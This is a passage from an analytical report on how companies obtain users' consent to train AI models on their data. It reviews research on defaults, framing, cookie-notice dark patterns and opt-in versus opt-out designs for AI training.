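A company's opt-out statistics show how many users did not opt out of training, but not why. Some may not care, or may know about the training and consider it a fair exchange for a useful product. Others may never have heard of it, may have given up looking for the setting, or may believe that refusing would make no difference.

The first two explanations, indifference and informed acceptance, serve companies' interests and are surely right for some customers. But a lack of objections is weak evidence for either. VSCO's rule about free members' photos was already in its terms by February 2025, when The Phoblographer wrote about it, but members didn't protest until more than a year later, when Migaj noticed the wording. Some of those who protested had presumably accepted the terms without knowing what they allowed.

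Businesses overlook defaults as well. According to PPC Land, the outdoor retailer REI discovered in June 2026 that Meta had automatically enrolled its advertising account in an AI image tool. By then, an advertisement with a deformed bicycle had run for about a week. If a marketing team can miss a default that alters its own advertisements, a private customer can easily miss one that has no visible effect.

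Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the German survey, 73% had heard of Meta's plans and 7% wanted to take part, so at least 66% knew about the plans and did not actively want their data used. If far fewer than 66% objected, most of the difference must have other causes, such as indifference, effort or resignation. Some may also have known about the training but not about the objection form.

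A later objection cannot undo training that has already happened, according to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). It still works for future training, but whether photos of a user on someone else's account are included depends on that account holder's choice. A user with 15 years of public posts may understandably conclude that it is too late to object, and a company should not count that resignation as agreement.

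A low opt-out rate can hide widespread opposition. Suppose a company emails 10,000 customers and 4,000 read the message. Of these, 2,400 would rather not take part, 600 look for the setting and 300 manage to turn training off. The company could truthfully report that 97% of customers left training on, although 60% of those who read the email were against it.

The company's own records would show where those customers dropped out, and interviews could show why. Each explanation predicts something different.

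| Explanation | What customers would say in interviews | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | They do not mind, even after a clear explanation | Few opt out, even when a notice offers a one-tap refusal |
| Informed acceptance | They describe the training correctly and give a reason for allowing it | Many open the setting and leave it on |
| Ignorance | They did not know, and object once they do | Opt-outs jump after a clear notice or news coverage |
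| Effort | They object but could not find or finish the process | Many start the process and abandon it |
| Resignation | They object and know how to opt out, but see no point | New customers opt out more often than those with years of stored data |

No single row would be conclusive. New customers may be younger or more cautious than old ones, for example, and people who open a setting and leave it on may not have understood it. Meta could test the effort explanation by comparing objections before and after it shortened its form, but press coverage changed over the same period, so a rise might reflect greater awareness. Giving the shorter form to a random half of users would have separated the effect of reduced effort from that of greater awareness.

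## Experiments on defaults and consent screens

For more than two decades, researchers have tested ways of presenting a choice by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Most of this work concerns survey invitations, organ donation and cookie notices. The few experiments on consent to AI training involve typed questions and a bargaining game, so applying their results to photos and voice recordings requires extrapolation.

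### The same question in different formats

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. When people had to tick a box marked "Notify me", 48.2% agreed. When they had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse, 96.3% agreed by leaving the box empty.

The two boxes differed in wording as well as in default. To separate these effects, Johnson and colleagues asked another 235 people to choose "yes" or "no", with one answer or neither preselected. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 1,920 Americans. The table shows the share who agreed to be contacted.

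| Wording | Preselected answer | 2002 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | Refusal | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Notify me" | None | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me" | Agreement | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Refusal | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | None | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Agreement | 76.9% | 27.6% |

In a 2002 experiment, preselecting agreement instead of refusal raised the agreement rate by about 30 percentage points. In a 2023 experiment, the preselected option made no difference overall, but the wording had a very large effect.

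Many people may have missed the "NOT". When Chandrashekar and colleagues offered some participants information about organ donation, which was less popular, the wording effect reversed, with 24.9% accepting it under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative wording. Both results would follow if about three quarters of people answered as though the "NOT" were absent. A training switch labelled "Do not use my images" could therefore record the opposite of what many users want.

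Under the positive wording, almost everyone in the replication agreed even when refusal was preselected. That left little room for the default to have an effect, so the result does not show that defaults are harmless. On organ donation itself, 73.5% agreed when donation was the default and 62.5% when it was not, a much smaller gap than in the original study, where the figures were 82% and 42%.

### The average effect and its causes

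Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. When the outcome was a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the results, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual convention.

The effects varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 cases, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two, and chance could not explain about 98% of the variation. The average shift of 27 points is therefore not a reliable prediction for any particular AI training setting. The average may also be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured large effects, but Chandrashekar and colleagues cite later work in which small design changes had larger effects in published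 studies than in trials by US government teams.

Psychologists propose three reasons why people keep defaults. First, keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it means reading, searching and clicking. Second, people may take the preselected option as advice from whoever designed the choice. Third, people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

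To compare these causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger them. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw an implied recommendation or an attachment to the current state, but the effort of switching made no visible difference. This evidence is weak because the coders were guessing what participants had felt. The studies also hardly varied the effort of switching, so the result is no reason to think that effort has no effect when opting out takes many steps. On TikTok, opting out of AI training takes 19 actions by Surfshark's count.

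Each cause suggests a different remedy. A shorter route to the setting reduces the effort of changing it, and a plain statement that the company benefits from the setting might weaken the implied recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the designer. Attachment to the current setting is harder to address among existing users, who may regard any setting they have had for years as normal.

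White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports experiments that varied how long people had to decide. Defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. This may help explain why preselection had little effect in the 2023 replication, where the participants' task was to answer the questions, but a large effect on cookie notices, which interrupt people who came to a website for something else.

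### Cookie notices with 82,890 visitors

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie notices on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors, who did not know at first that they were in a study. In one experiment, which compared nine notices, highlighting the only button, "Accept", raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop.

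Ticking the boxes in advance had a far larger effect. On notices that listed categories of cookies, 83.55% of the people who responded accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% (two people out of 1,239) when the boxes were empty. Most people in both groups probably just pressed the button and moved on, but the website recorded this as consent in the first group and refusal in the second.

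Figures from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, show a similar pattern in about three million decisions on 2,000 websites. The acceptance rate was 5.59% when boxes were unticked and 98.84% when they were ticked. Because the websites chose their own designs, visitors who saw ticked boxes may have differed in other ways from those who saw unticked ones. The German experiment is therefore better evidence that the ticks caused the difference.

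### A missing "reject" button

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed cookie pop-ups as they browsed. Each participant saw eight designs several times. Moving "reject all" from the first page to a later one raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Listing purposes or companies on the first page reduced consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. However, only 17 of the 1,280 answers selected specific purposes or companies one by one. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the first page, so they would not have seen an option to refuse on the second.

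People consented at the same rate whether they saw a pop-up that blocked the website or a banner that did not, but they ignored the banner far more often. A company that treats silence as permission for AI training therefore gains from a banner that people overlook, while one that needs a positive answer gains from a screen they cannot skip.

The experiment by Nouwens and colleagues had a small sample of 40 people, most of them young and with a degree. The researchers expected such people to understand consent screens better than average, but 25 of the 40 said their answers did not fully match the privacy settings they wanted, most often blaming the design.

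When people agree to consent requests out of habit, the effect of a design can be hard to detect. In the first of two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), many people agreed to every request, so designs that steered them towards agreement could change little. In the second experiment, the designs steered people towards privacy, and about ten times as many people changed their answers between designs. Placing one option behind a "Manage options" button also made people feel more in control, whichever option it was. A company therefore cannot show that its consent screen is fair by reporting that users feel in control.

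### Experiments on consent to AI training

Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming referendums and then asked whether they would donate their anonymised questions to train an open-source Swiss model. No answer was preselected, and 91.7% agreed.

Some participants also saw a label explaining how the system handled data, a panel of detailed controls, or both. Neither changed the rate of agreement, though so few people refused that the experiment could hardly have detected an increase. The panel let people limit what they shared, what it could be used for, and where and how long the researchers stored it. Many set limits that a simple "yes" would not have recorded.

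The 91.7% figure is a high estimate for a commercial assistant. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and all had already agreed to help with research. The project was also non-commercial. The donation was simulated, but participants learned this only afterwards. In noyb's survey, 7% of German users wanted Meta to train on their data. The two surveys asked different questions, but trust in the recipient and the purpose of the training probably account for much of the gap.

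A default can also produce refusals that nobody chose individually. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studied websites that carry a machine-readable signal against AI training. On lists of Czech and Slovak sites, a single platform's default had produced about three quarters of the signals. Critics of AI training who cite counts of these signals as evidence of opposition make the same mistake as companies that cite low opt-out rates as evidence of support.

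### Four designs in AI products

Deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, steers people toward choices they would not make if informed. *Cookiescanner* (2023) describes five strategies: nagging (interrupting what the user is trying to do), obstruction (making a choice harder than necessary), sneaking (hiding information), interface interference (highlighting or hiding options) and forced action (requiring a step before the user can use a function). None of the experiments above tested the AI products' own screens, so applying their results to these products is partly guesswork.

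Google's Save Media setting starts on for people who had an older history setting on. Experiments have measured how much people tend to stick with an existing default. These users have two reasons to leave Save Media on, because changing it takes effort and the history setting may feel like their own decision. But the experiments did not test carrying an answer over from one question to another. An inherited setting might have a larger effect than an ordinary default, because many users may never realise there is a new question. Whether this counts as sneaking depends on how clearly the notice explains the change.

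A prominent "accept" button above a small preset toggle combines two kinds of interface interference. Anthropic's 2025 notice about Claude, for instance, had the training switch already on. Utz and colleagues measured the effects of a highlighted button and of ticked boxes separately. Both increased acceptance, so the combination very probably does too, but the two figures cannot simply be added to get the size of the combined effect. Someone who presses "accept" to agree to new terms may also not realise that they are confirming the toggle.

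When people turn off Gemini's activity setting, they lose its connections to services such as Flights and Spotify, which resembles forced action. The closest evidence comes from Utz and colleagues' follow-up survey, in which 28 of the 94 people who described what would happen if they declined cookies expected to lose access to the website. Very few visitors took the survey, so that share is uncertain. If an imagined loss makes people accept cookies, a real one should discourage refusal at least as much, but none of these experiments removed features from people who refused.

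9to5Google saw a notice about Google's new settings appear while someone was using Circle to Search. The experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* suggest that a preset answer influences people more when they are in a hurry. Of the 61 people in the cookie survey who had clicked a notice, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. If a similar notice appeared while Mara was waiting to learn the dose of her tablets, she would probably press whatever button made it go away. A company could instead ask her after answering her question, or the next time she opened the app with nothing urgent to do.

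### Whether opt-in would yield enough data

The main argument for training by default is that too few people would opt in. The cookie figures give a rough idea of how many might. If an assistant had 100 million users and they agreed at the rate Cookiebot recorded for unticked boxes, 5.6 million would opt in. At the far lower rate on the German shopping site, 160,000 would. These estimates are far apart, and people's choices about cookies are a poor guide to their choices about photos. But even 160,000 people might be enough for some kinds of fine-tuning.

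These rates come from screens where people had to tick boxes, a different design from an opt-in question with two equally prominent buttons. When Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between "yes" and "no" with neither preselected, 88.5% agreed under the positive wording, almost as many as when "yes" was preselected. They warn against treating this as people's true preference in other settings, because the participants had just volunteered for a survey. Still, companies that predict opt-in will fail often seem to assume that the switch would be hidden in a menu, which the law does not require.

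### Whether volunteers would be representative

The argument about quality is stronger. If a share *r* of users volunteers, the volunteers differ from all users by

volunteers' average − all users' average = (1 − *r*) × (volunteers' average − non-volunteers' average).

Suppose 10% of users who share their recordings have a strong regional accent, compared with 20% of users who don't. If 7% of users opt in, the accent is 9.3 percentage points rarer in the training data than among all users. If 97% stay in because training is on by default, the difference is only 0.3 points. Data collected by default therefore represents a company's customers more accurately, though not people who don't use the product.

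However, a developer does not have to use volunteers' data in proportion to who signs up. A million volunteers would include 100,000 with the accent, and the developer could select more of their recordings or recruit more people who have it. Women were less willing than men in the German survey, but if the same rates held across the EU and half of Meta's users were women, more than five million women would still volunteer. Meta could easily train on equal numbers of men and women.

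Balancing works only for traits the developer knows about. People with serious illnesses might be less willing to share photos of their medicines, and a model trained on volunteers might then be worse at reading unusual labels. Johnson and colleagues found that age, sex, education, nationality and time spent online did not predict who agreed to be contacted. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was small and its participants all already belonged to a survey panel.

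Asking for consent can also change what people do. In five experiments described in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people played a game in which one player proposes how to split a small sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money.

In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested whether consent itself caused such changes. Most participants opted in to AI training without reading how it would use their decisions, and they played much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. The study does not fully separate the effect of reading from differences between people who choose to read and those who don't. Either way, the same problem would arise if a company trained by default and explained this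 clearly, because it would still have both informed and uninformed users. By analogy, if Mara knew about the training, she might move the bank letter before photographing the bottle. Her photo would then be less typical, but it would also reveal less private information.

Evidence from speech would be more conclusive. A fair test would be to train one speech recogniser on volunteers' recordings and another on recordings collected by default, then compare their errors for speakers of each accent. None of the studies here did this. Apple asks Siri users for their audio, and Google and OpenAI ask users of their chatbots, so all three evidently consider volunteers' audio worth collecting. But Google and OpenAI also train on transcripts by default, so their practice does not show that volunteers could supply all the data the companies want.

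### Other ways to ask

A forced choice requires users to answer before continuing, with neither option preselected. The company can't count inattention as agreement, and people who would never find a setting still get to choose. The question also interrupts users, so its timing and wording matter. Results from Nouwens and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit would disappear if refusing took an extra screen.

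Payment could bring in people who see no reason to help a company for free. It would also let a developer seek out the speakers or kinds of photos it lacks. Paying 50,000 people €10 each would cost €500,000 before administrative costs, which a large developer could afford. But payment would also skew the sample toward people who need the money, and they may accept risks that others refuse. None of these experiments compared paid and unpaid consent to AI training. The Swiss researchers paid some participants for completing the study, whether or not they donated.

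Separate consent for each type of data would let Mara share typed questions but withhold photos and voice recordings. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which examines AI features in messaging services, recommends opt-in consent for training. It also suggests asking for permission to train separately from permission to use an AI feature, and says that people who refuse training should still be able to use the feature where possible. The cookie experiments suggest that more detailed choices reduce blanket agreement, but that few people will work through a long list. Three switches, for text, images and audio, would be easier to use than a list of hundreds of companies.

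Some conversations may need stronger protection than a setting that turns training on or off. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, proposes a "Sealed Mode" for people who talk to a chatbot about matters such as symptoms, medication and grief. Christakis argues that warning labels are not enough, because these conversations feel confidential but little restricts company insiders' access to them.

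A protective default may not last if the company wants the data. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, Willis notes that such schemes assume people with weak preferences will stay with any default. A company could undermine that assumption by asking again every few weeks until a tired user agrees. The paper on encryption recommends renewing consent periodically, which would give people a chance to change their minds. To keep renewal from becoming nagging, a company would have to ask people who had agreed as often as those who had refused, and stop training on new data from anyone who did not answer.
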